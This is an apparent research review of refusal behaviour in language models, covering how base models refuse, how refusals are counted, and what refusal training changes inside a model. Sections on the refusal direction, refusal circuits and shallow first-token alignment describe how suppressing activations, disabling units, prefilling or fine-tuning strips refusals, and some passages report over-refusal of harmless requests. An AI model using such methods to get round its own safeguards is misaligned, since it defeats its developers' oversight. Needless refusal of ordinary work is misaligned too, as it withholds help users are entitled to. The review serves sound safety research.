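The total can never exceed the highest number in the last column, 0.90, so the example falls short of Pythia's 100%. In a real model, the description of the assistant may also change how often it refuses. The way the researchers generated text may matter more. Kissane and colleagues had their models always take the most probable next token, so a model apologises whenever an apology is the most probable opening, even by a small margin, and never otherwise. If the Pythia check used the same method, a modest shift in probability could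 have turned many requests into refusals at once.

All four explanations can be true at once because they affect different parts of the sum. Ordinary web text determines how often human speakers refuse. ChatGPT transcripts give the model an assistant that often refuses, and make an assistant a more likely speaker when a prompt looks like a chat. Filtering removes examples of speakers who help with harmful requests. The prompt determines how much weight each speaker gets.

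Wang and colleagues' experiments with Olmo fit this account. "Sure" and "I'm sorry" were both among the model's six most probable ways to begin a reply to a harmful request. For harmless requests, the apology was no longer on the list. When the researchers supplied the first few words of the reply themselves, the model refused between 18% and 99% of unsafe requests, depending on the opening. With an apology as the opening, it also refused 89% of safe requests, so evidently the model usually continues a refusal once it has begun, even when the request gives no reason for one.

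There is also evidence that base models already contain a helpful character that an assistant prompt could evoke. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified an internal signal that marks assistant-like behaviour in tuned models, then strengthened it in the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while those models completed sentences such as "My job is to". As the signal grew stronger, the completions increasingly described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants. The study didn't measure refusals in the base models, so it shows that the character exists before post-training but not that it causes the refusals.

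A more direct test would change only the label on the reply. One reader of *Base LLMs refuse too* predicted that a base model would write a "henchman" as much less scrupulous than an "assistant". Kissane and colleagues used only the assistant label, so their results don't show how much of the 48% depends on it.

### What counts as a refusal

All these refusal rates depend on a rule for recognising refusals. Kissane and colleagues used a list of stock phrases, which they expected to miss some refusals, especially from base models, whose wording is less predictable. They also read some of the replies themselves as a check.

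Counting phrases can also overstate how often a model refuses. On HarmBench, Yu and colleagues looked for an explicit refusal in the first 150 characters of each reply, and separately used a model called Llama Guard 3 to classify whether the reply was harmful. For Llama-3-8B, 55.35% of replies counted as refusals and 48.43% as harmful. These add up to 103.78%, so at least 3.78% of replies counted as both, as a reply would if it apologized and then gave the requested text. The Mistral figures add up to only 78%, so at least 22% of its replies counted as neither.

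Replacing the list of phrases with an automated judge doesn't fully solve this. For Olmo, Wang and colleagues used WildGuard, a model that labels refusals and harmful content separately. Of the replies that didn't refuse an unsafe request, it labelled 62% harmful, though that label also covers replies that only begin to comply or repeat the request. But *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that automated judges can label a harmful reply harmless when it opens with a stock refusal. WildGuard's training data contains no replies that are both refusals and harmful. When Wang and colleagues started the replies with an apology, WildGuard labelled only 0.1% of them harmful, and the rate may be that low partly because WildGuard was responding to the apology itself.

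The format of the prompt matters at least as much. When Kissane and colleagues gave the Gemma base model its own chat template, it mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so they changed the template slightly, partly by labelling the reply "assistant" instead of "model". The change was reasonable, but the refusal rate applies to a format chosen to get sensible replies. They also warn against reading much into the exact rates.

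Even the punctuation and spacing around an opening word can change how often a base model refuses. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, changing only these raised Olmo's refusal rate on unsafe requests from 38% to 82%. The same change made refusals less common in the two Qwen3 base models they also tried.

The share of harmful replies also depends on which requests are used. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 classified the Qwen-2.5-7B base model's replies as harmful for 7.5% of the requests in AdvBench, about a third of those in HarmBench, and 61.5% of the unsafe ones in XSTest.

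### Refusals from ignorance

A base model can learn from people to turn down an awkward request by saying either "I won't" or "I don't know how". Kissane and colleagues call it an "incompetent refusal" when the model claims that it doesn't understand or isn't capable. They saw such refusals from LLaMA 1 when they strengthened its internal signal for refusing, and from Pythia when its prompt described a polite assistant. These replies count towards the refusal rate, but they are weak evidence that the model treats the request as wrong.

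If a model refused because it was generally confused, it should refuse harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. The three original base models refused only 3% of harmless requests on average, which suggests that they were responding to something about the harmful ones. Part of that could be difficulty, if the harmful requests called for more specialised knowledge. No refusal rate for harmless requests was reported for Pythia with the added introduction, so it may have refused 100% of harmful requests because it had started refusing almost everything.

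Instruction-tuned models can have the same problem. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. The paper calls this its base model because the researchers went on to train it further, but it was already instruction-tuned. The model was scored as refusing every request, but an automated judge rated the language of 96.2% of these responses as poor, and the model often failed to engage with the request at all. It also did badly on harmless requests in Hausa. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that most of its apparent safety came from being bad at Hausa.

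The two kinds of refusal may be related inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared questions a model can't answer, such as ones about people who don't exist, with similarly worded questions it shouldn't answer. The paper found that the two kinds of refusal share much of their internal processing and become easier to tell apart in the later layers. It tested only instruction-tuned models, so it is unclear whether base models work the same way.

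A better test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject that needs about the same knowledge. If a base model answers the harmless request well and refuses the harmful one, it probably didn't refuse because it lacked the knowledge. If it fails at both, its refusal is not evidence of what a more capable base model would do.

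## What refusal training changes inside a model

Chat models refuse harmful requests far more often than the base models they came from, but refusal rates don't show whether training also damaged the knowledge needed to answer. Most of the evidence suggests that refusal training mainly makes a model less likely to answer and removes little of what it knows. However, much of this evidence comes from small models and harmless facts, and some training methods also change the answers themselves.

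### Reweighting and erasure

Let ρ(*x*) be the probability that a model refuses request *x*, and let *a(y | x)* be the probability that it gives answer *y* when it doesn't refuse. The overall probability of answer *y* is then

$$p(y\mid x)=\big(1-\rho(x)\big)\,a(y\mid x)$$

Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the model before and after refusal training. Under the reweighting hypothesis, refusals become likelier and the answers behind them stay the same:

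$$\rho_1(x)>\rho_0(x)\quad\text{and}\quad a_1(y\mid x)=a_0(y\mid x)$$

Under the erasure hypothesis, the answers get worse too. If *q(y)* measures how useful an answer would be to someone trying to carry out the request, then

$$\rho_1(x)>\rho_0(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_y a_1(y\mid x)\,q(y)<\sum_y a_0(y\mid x)\,q(y)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses half the time and its answers have an average usefulness of 0.6. Counting refusals as zero, the average usefulness per request is 0.3. Training then raises the refusal rate to 95%. If it changes nothing else, the average falls to 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. If it also halves the usefulness of the answers, the average falls to 0.015. The two resulting models would score almost the same on an ordinary safety test. But if someone gets the refusal rate back down to 50%, the average returns to 0.3 for the first model and rises to only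 0.15 for the second.

The hypotheses also lead to different predictions about a model's internals. If training only reweights, a small change to the parameters might be enough, facts should still be stored where they were, and a little further training should bring the answers back. If training erases knowledge, restoring the answers should take about as much work as teaching them to a model that never had them. In an intermediate case, a model may still know a good answer but now be more likely to write a vague one. Its answers would be worse, as the erasure formula requires, but quick relearning would reveal that it had kept the knowledge.

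Researchers have to compare a model's answers to each request before and after refusal training. The training has most effect on the most alarming requests, so the requests the model still answers are milder, and its average answer can change even if its answer to each of those requests stays the same. The "before" model should already follow instructions, because a base model can give poor answers, such as a page of user names, for reasons unrelated to refusals.

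There is a theoretical reason to expect reweighting from reinforcement learning. The objective used for InstructGPT was a reward *r(x, y)* minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the supervised model. The model that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that every refusal of a harmful request earns the same reward, and every answer earns the same lower one. All the answers then become less likely by the same factor, which is exactly reweighting. If the rewards differ by 2 and β is 0.5, the odds of a refusal rise by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and a refusal rate of 50% becomes 98%.

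Real training differs from this in at least two ways. Graders may well score a detailed harmful answer lower than a vague one, which would favour vague answers. Training also adjusts parameters that the model uses for everything else, so it can disturb things the reward doesn't measure.

### Where a model keeps its facts

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared where the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B store simple facts. This model processes text in 32 layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers gave the model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked it whether the statement was true. They then ran the statement again, but replaced the activations at one token and one layer with those from a matching true statement, such as "The city of Paris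 is in France". If the swap shifted the model's output towards "TRUE", the activations at that position carried information about the fact. They repeated this for every token and layer to map where the model stores such facts.

The base and tuned maps were nearly identical, with correlations from 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The two versions of Mistral-7B gave similar results. One of the seven sets came from facts in a post-training dataset, so the match also held for facts that post-training had covered.

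Du and colleagues also swapped activations between the two versions. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse swap often failed. Post-training evidently kept the old way of representing a fact and added new ones. Similarly, a detector trained on the base model to separate true from false statements worked about as well on the tuned model as a detector trained on the tuned model itself.

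This is evidence against wholesale erasure, but we can infer little from it about dangerous knowledge. The statements are about topics such as cities, Spanish vocabulary and which of two numbers is larger, and no developer trains a model to withhold such facts. The maps also show where information matters but not how much of it there is. Before calculating the correlations, the researchers set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides small differences.

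### The refusal direction

Refusals changed more than facts did. A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and its average activations on harmless ones. If *h_l(x)* is the list of activations at layer *l* for request *x*, *H* is a set of harmful requests and *S* a set of harmless ones, the direction at that layer is

$$r_l=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h_l(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}h_l(x)$$

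The refusal component of a model's activations is called a direction because a list of numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* showed that strengthening this component makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, while suppressing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones. If a direction taken from one model has these effects in another, the two models probably produce refusals in a similar way.

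Du and colleagues extracted a direction from each of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and Meta's instruction-tuned model. They applied all three directions to the instruction-tuned model. The table shows how often that model refused.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused, direction suppressed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
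|---|---|---|
| None (model left alone) | 98% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned model. It worked a little better in the supervised version, where adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but suppressing it changed nothing. The base and tuned refusal directions are also very different, while the directions for truth and falsehood are very similar across all three versions.

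Kissane and colleagues mostly tested transfer the other way, from chat models to base models, and had more success. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction raised the base model's refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%, and suppressing it nearly eliminated refusals. They concluded that post-training had strengthened mechanisms the base models already had.

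Kissane and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, who tested the same Qwen and Gemma pairs and again found that the base direction transferred poorly to the tuned model. Both groups accept that directions transfer from tuned to base models, though Du and colleagues rely on the earlier work for this. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis. Kissane and colleagues stress that the base model already responds to the tuned model's direction, while Du and colleagues stress that the tuned model no longer depends on the base model's direction.

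The asymmetry may arise because the base direction is a poor measurement of refusal. Llama's base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between its averages may reflect what the requests were about more than refusal. The tuned model refuses almost every harmful request, so its averages separate refusing from answering much more cleanly.

LLaMA 1 7B, which was trained before ChatGPT, fits less well with the idea that post-training strengthens a refusal mechanism the base model already has. Adding a refusal direction still made the base model refuse, but suppressing one didn't stop its refusals. Suppressing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals in Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, but suppressing the base model's direction did not. Post-training may have created more of the refusal mechanism in this model, perhaps because its pretraining data contained no chatbot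 refusals. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than the others, which could explain some of the difference.

### A small set of parameters

A direction describes a model's activations, but training changes its parameters. Each layer consists mainly of an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, often called an MLP, which transforms each token's activations separately. Yu and colleagues searched the feed-forward parts for what they call a refusal circuit, a small set of units that could produce refusals by itself and without which the model would comply.

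Researchers found a refusal circuit in both base models they studied, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and in a Mistral model that was probably instruction-tuned. Each circuit contained under 1% of its model's parameters. The models refused every harmful request in the BeaverTails test when only the circuit's units were active in the feed-forward layers, and refused none when only the circuit was disabled.

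The 100% figure is limited evidence, because a network that could only apologise would also score 100%. Disabling the circuit is a better test. On HarmBench, this raised the share of harmful replies from 48% to 91% in Llama and from 33% to 89% in Qwen, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units had a much smaller effect. So the circuit causes refusals. The result also fits reweighting, since both base models could produce harmful text for most of the requests they had been refusing.

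Two things limit that conclusion. The automated judge checked whether a reply was harmful but not whether its instructions would work. The search also rewarded the rest of the network for writing harmful answers, so it may have found units that suppress such answers by some means other than refusal.

Yu and colleagues then trained Llama's base model to refuse and repeated the search at successive checkpoints. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints fell gradually from 0.98 to 0.78 over the first 20 checkpoints, and the overlap between the original circuit and later ones was about 0.60. Each search started from the previous circuit, which would keep the results similar, so the gradual change is weak evidence that the refusal machinery itself moved slowly.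 Independent searches of the same model found circuits with an overlap of only 0.26, and each of these could produce refusals. A model seems to have many overlapping sets of units that can produce refusals, rather than a single refusal circuit.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested up to 30 harmful requests from each of three test sets, all of which the safety-trained model had refused and the other had answered. In a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, copying the feed-forward parameters restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals on the three sets, while copying the attention parameters restored 5, 2 and 10. Copying the feed-forward parameters also worked better in a second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers added the feed-forward layers in blocks of four,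 layers 8 to 11 were the best block to add first in all six searches.

The 7-billion-parameter model without safety training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model that has already had post-training, so these models are not clean examples of a base model and its tuned version. Even so, the result shows that much of what safety training adds can be moved from one model to another without moving the whole network.

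However, copying more blocks sometimes reduced refusals, and in the DeepSeek pair, copying all the feed-forward parameters also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests. Feed-forward layers are also thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge, so training that changes refusals there could affect that knowledge too.

### Bypassed features and wrappers

Researchers had already suspected that fine-tuning hides abilities more than it removes them. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models on artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter appears in a string, and then fine-tuned them on related ones. In many cases, removing between 5 and 15 units restored the original skill, which fine-tuning had seemed to replace. This suggested that fine-tuning had added a thin layer of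 processing, which they call a wrapper, on top of the skill.

They also tested the idea on a language model trained to write children's stories. The model had learned to include plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned it to avoid them. After one version of this training, 12% of its stories still had a twist, the same share as for a comparison model that had seen no stories with twists in pretraining, so the ability seemed to be gone. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the original model's stories had twists, compared with 31% of the comparison model's.

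By this relearning test, the ability was not lost, at least for plot twists in a very small model. But a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, altered the original skills more. This matters for refusal training because how much survives depends on the learning rate the developer chooses.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied a behaviour closer to refusal. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies, to stop GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, from writing abusive text. On prompts chosen to provoke such text, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The parts of the network that they had earlier found to promote swear words and insults hardly changed. For every set of parameters, the cosine similarity between the values before and after training was above 0.99, where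 1 means that two lists of numbers point the same way. The researchers concluded that many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted the activations to avoid the toxic parts, which still worked when reactivated.

Later work supports the idea that the toxic parts survive, but not this account of how the model avoids them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The parameters again barely changed, but lower activation of the toxic units explained only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the feed-forward units. In each model, a little over half of the units shifted away from toxicity and the others towards it, with a net reduction in toxicity.

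That is good evidence against deletion, but abusive language is a matter of style. A model can stop swearing by choosing other words, whereas a model that gives bad instructions for a difficult procedure may have lost some of the steps.

### The first few tokens of a reply

If refusal training only reweights, a tuned model that has begun to answer should continue much as it would have before. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers that another model had written. At each position *k* in an answer, they compared the tuned and base models' predictions for the next token *v*, given the request and the answer so far:

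$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base and tuned models' predictions, which is zero when they agree exactly, was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller afterwards. The tuned models had become very unlikely to start a harmful answer, but once one was under way, they predicted the rest much as the base models did.

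Qi and colleagues also gave the base models the opening of a refusal. Harmful replies then fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, depending on the wording, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. Olmo's base model also tended to continue a refusal that had been started. Since a base model can already complete a refusal, training can make it look safe just by making the opening more likely.

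The paper suggests that training takes this shortcut because people who write demonstrations refuse straight away, and almost never begin to help and then change their minds. It suggests a similar gap in reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own replies. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it is seldom penalised for what follows a harmful opening, because it rarely writes one.

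*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that tuned models' activations separate harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply gets longer. The paper finds this signal mainly at the tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn, and much less at the tokens of the reply. A tuned model can therefore continue a harmful reply even though its activations distinguish that reply from a harmless one.

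The training method also affects how far into a reply the change extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that presents its examples in stages. Over the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe replies, total suppression of the unsafe text was about three times as strong with staged training. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard training.

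A model trained this way no longer fits the reweighting formula, because training has changed what it writes after it starts to answer. It may still have the knowledge. The unsafe words have become less likely throughout the reply, but only a relearning test would show whether the model could easily produce them again.

### How the training method matters

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of the training method, because companies also use different data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second added, before each reply, written reasoning about whether the request was harmful. The third, ORPO, used pairs of better and worse replies. The two supervised methods used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety prompts,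 but ORPO required a different set of 11,179 pairs, so the data were only roughly matched.

Every training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. The part of the network with the largest effect on refusals also differed by method. In Llama, it was a single attention component after ordinary fine-tuning and a feed-forward layer after training with reasoning.

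Behaviour also varied with the training method. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, many of them disguised, the Gemma base model gave harmful replies 72% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 31%, training with reasoning to 8%, and ORPO to zero. But ORPO also made Gemma refuse 32% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 0.8% for training with reasoning. Two refusal-trained models can therefore differ both in what they refuse and in the internal mechanisms that produce the refusals.

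Whether refusals and knowledge are separate inside a model also seems to depend on the model. Nguyen and colleagues asked their trained models exam questions while pushing the models' activations increasingly far in the refusal direction. In the Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% and then to zero, while Gemma's stayed between 53% and 55%. This suggests that heavy-handed training is more likely to damage knowledge in some models than in others, but it doesn't show that refusal training would lower Llama's accuracy in the same way, because pushing activations is much cruder than training.

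All three models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones, so the pattern may differ in larger models.

### Forgetting

Post-training makes models worse at some questions. An average score can hide this, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another scores the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks individual questions. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before post-training and wrongly afterwards, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right.

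Most of their tests are multiple choice, where lucky guesses look like knowledge that later disappears. Two models guessing at random between two options would show 25% forgetting without knowing anything. With *k* options and average accuracy *ā*, the forgetting expected from luck is

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\times\big(1-\bar a_{\text{after}}\big)$$

The first factor estimates the share of questions the model got right by guessing, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the questions go from right to wrong. Guessing accounts for (0.2 ÷ 3) × 0.3, or 2% of the questions, which leaves 8% as real forgetting.

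Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of model and training, and that larger models forgot less. The losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics improved considerably.

This is the best evidence for some form of erasure, but much of it may have another explanation. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found models that ignored the required format or buried the answer in computer code. The scoring could miss such answers, and they warn that their measure can reflect a failure to bring out knowledge that is still there. The study also measures the effect of post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from learning to refuse.

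Yu and colleagues test this more directly, because they trained two base models on safety data alone. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and MMLU, a large set of exam questions across many subjects.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.3 | 65.4 | 83.1 | 74.2 |
| Supervised, ordinary | 45.8 | 63.8 | 80.5 | 71.9 |
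| Supervised, refusal circuit only | 48.9 | 64.9 | 83.2 | 74.1 |
| Supervised, random units only | 49.1 | 64.5 | 84.1 | 74.2 |
| Supervised, "safety neurons" only | 31.5 | 57.8 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Preference, ordinary | 49.5 | 65.5 | 86.8 | 74.0 |

Ordinary supervised training on refusals lowered scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points, while preference training lowered them by less than a point, if at all. When the researchers restricted the supervised changes to the refusal circuit, most of the loss disappeared, so learning to refuse doesn't seem to require it. But restricting the changes to random units protected the scores about as well, which suggests that the benefit came from changing fewer parameters. Which units were trained mattered more for safety. Averaged over four training runs, Llama gave harmful replies to 5% of HarmBench requests when training changed only the circuit, and to 20% when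 it changed only random units.

The "safety neurons" row, from an earlier method that Yu and colleagues tested for comparison, is a reason not to generalise. With this method, Llama lost almost 19 points in mathematics. It also refused 86% of the harmless requests in XSTest, so it may have refused some of the mathematics questions too. We can't tell from the score alone whether it had lost the ability to answer them.

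The order of training can matter too. Son and colleagues taught models to refuse both harmful questions and questions they couldn't answer. When they taught the safety refusals first, the models became substantially worse at general tasks and at answering factual questions. When they reversed the order, the models learned both kinds of refusal without getting much worse.

None of these tests covers the knowledge that refusal training is meant to keep from users. A model could keep its MMLU score and still become worse at answering questions about weapons. Testing for that requires measuring dangerous capability in the same model with and without its refusals.

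### Weaker answers after a refusal

In a discussion of Kissane and colleagues' results, one person who tests models for dangerous capabilities reported that getting past a refusal with a clever prompt or a few examples usually produces a weaker answer than fine-tuning the model does. The evaluator saw this mainly with extreme requests, such as plans to kill very large numbers of people, and much less with ordinary crimes such as car theft. The evaluator cited no figures or published tests, and another participant doubted that requests about hacking or biology would count as extreme.

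If the pattern is real, it contradicts strict reweighting, because the answers a model gives once it stops refusing are worse than those it could give. But it is poor evidence of lost knowledge, since fine-tuning brings out the better answers. Reluctant speakers in the training data often give vague or half-hearted replies, and when a prompt has just overcome a model's refusal, the model may be predicting that kind of speaker. A base model could do the same without refusal training, so attributing the worse answers to that training would require comparing the base and refusal-trained models on the same requests.

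Whatever the cause, a tester who prompts a model past its refusals and gets a poor answer may underestimate what someone with the weights could get from it by training it further.

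## How much of a model's capability is already in the base model

If refusal training mostly hides abilities, a base model may already be able to do nearly everything its tuned version can. But post-training also includes a great deal of training in mathematics, coding and following instructions, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether that training adds abilities or only brings out existing ones.

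### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis. It states that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which format to use with users. They inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

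"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested how much of a model's capability is already in the base model by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and replies, with no reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves. People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's reply as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA's replies to those of a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

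The weakness of this evidence is that people may prefer an answer for its style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the Llama-3-8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the first copy answered 14.7% of the questions correctly and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers, it preferred the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time.

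Their main objection is that performance keeps rising with more examples. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following or questions that take several steps to answer. The score *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

If *b* were 4, sixteen times as many examples would double the score. The curve must eventually level off because no score can exceed 100%, but it was still rising at the sizes they tested. They also sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes continued to fall.

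This refutes the idea that a few examples are always enough, but it doesn't show that the later examples taught anything new. A model might need thousands of examples to learn to use an existing skill consistently. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

They tested new knowledge separately, with 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as who won, and a two-step question, such as who the winner's father is. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after they fine-tuned the model on the events.

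| Starting model | Direct, before | Direct, after | Two-step, before | Two-step, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 65 | 12 | 37 |
| Base model first trained on multi-step questions | 32 | 81 | 27 | 55 |

The paper concludes that post-training helps a model absorb new facts, but the post-trained model started ahead, so its higher final scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. It gained 49 points on direct questions, compared with 57 for the base model, and 28 points on two-step questions, compared with 25. Both models clearly learned facts that weren't in their pretraining data, so the strict claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining is false.

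### Lambert's elicitation view

Lambert defends a looser version of the hypothesis in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviour that the base model already has. He compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then improve the aerodynamics during the season. The best teams gain more during a season than from a change of chassis. Similarly, his group raised a small model's average score on its post-training tests from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

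Lambert nevertheless calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because the changes go far beyond style. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a base model can write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a wide range of other reasoning tests. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gives better results than earlier attempts to teach mathematics with as many as 14 million worked examples. Lambert takes this efficiency as support for elicitation, since a model that learns so much from so few problems probably had most of the ability already.

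He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks it is often safer to assume that pretraining already covered them. He also counts mid-training as part of elicitation, so published base models already include some of the gains he credits to elicitation.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Words like "knowledge" and "superficial" leave a lot of room for argument. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a way to replace them with a number. A task *T* consists of a range of possible inputs, such as school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length of the shortest computer program *P* that reaches that score:

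$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems by itself would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. The second quantity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model's weights θ:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

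The difference between them is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but simple with one. This allows for Raghavendra and colleagues' objection, because a task can be simple if the required score is 70% and very complex if it is 95%.

No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so the researchers built short programs in three ways and measured their lengths. Some programs contain a prompt with a few examples, some contain training data and fine-tune the model before using it, and some contain a small set of extra parameters to add to the model. The length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries.

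The programs use the model's predictions to compress the text they store. Each token takes up about as many bits as the model's loss on it, calculated with a base-2 logarithm, so examples that resemble what the model would write anyway take up almost no space. This is sensible because the aim is to measure only what the program adds to the model.

On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly worked by prompting, and the script for a prompting program takes 3,704 bits. If the Olmo3-32B program was one of these, its compressed prompt was about 650 bits, or 82 bytes. A program of 3,992 bits also raised Olmo3-7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43, on a standard scale that runs to 100.

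Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and even the largest programs hardly improved on that. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes, to reach its best score of 67.6%. After post-training, models gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, while post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

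Their results for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, fit this less well. Post-training raised its best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make the old best score easier to reach. Getting the pretrained model to 58.4% also took a program of about 50 billion bits. At 16 bits per parameter, that is roughly the size of the model, so the program could have replaced every weight. A program that large is poor evidence that the pretrained model already had the ability, although a much shorter one may exist.

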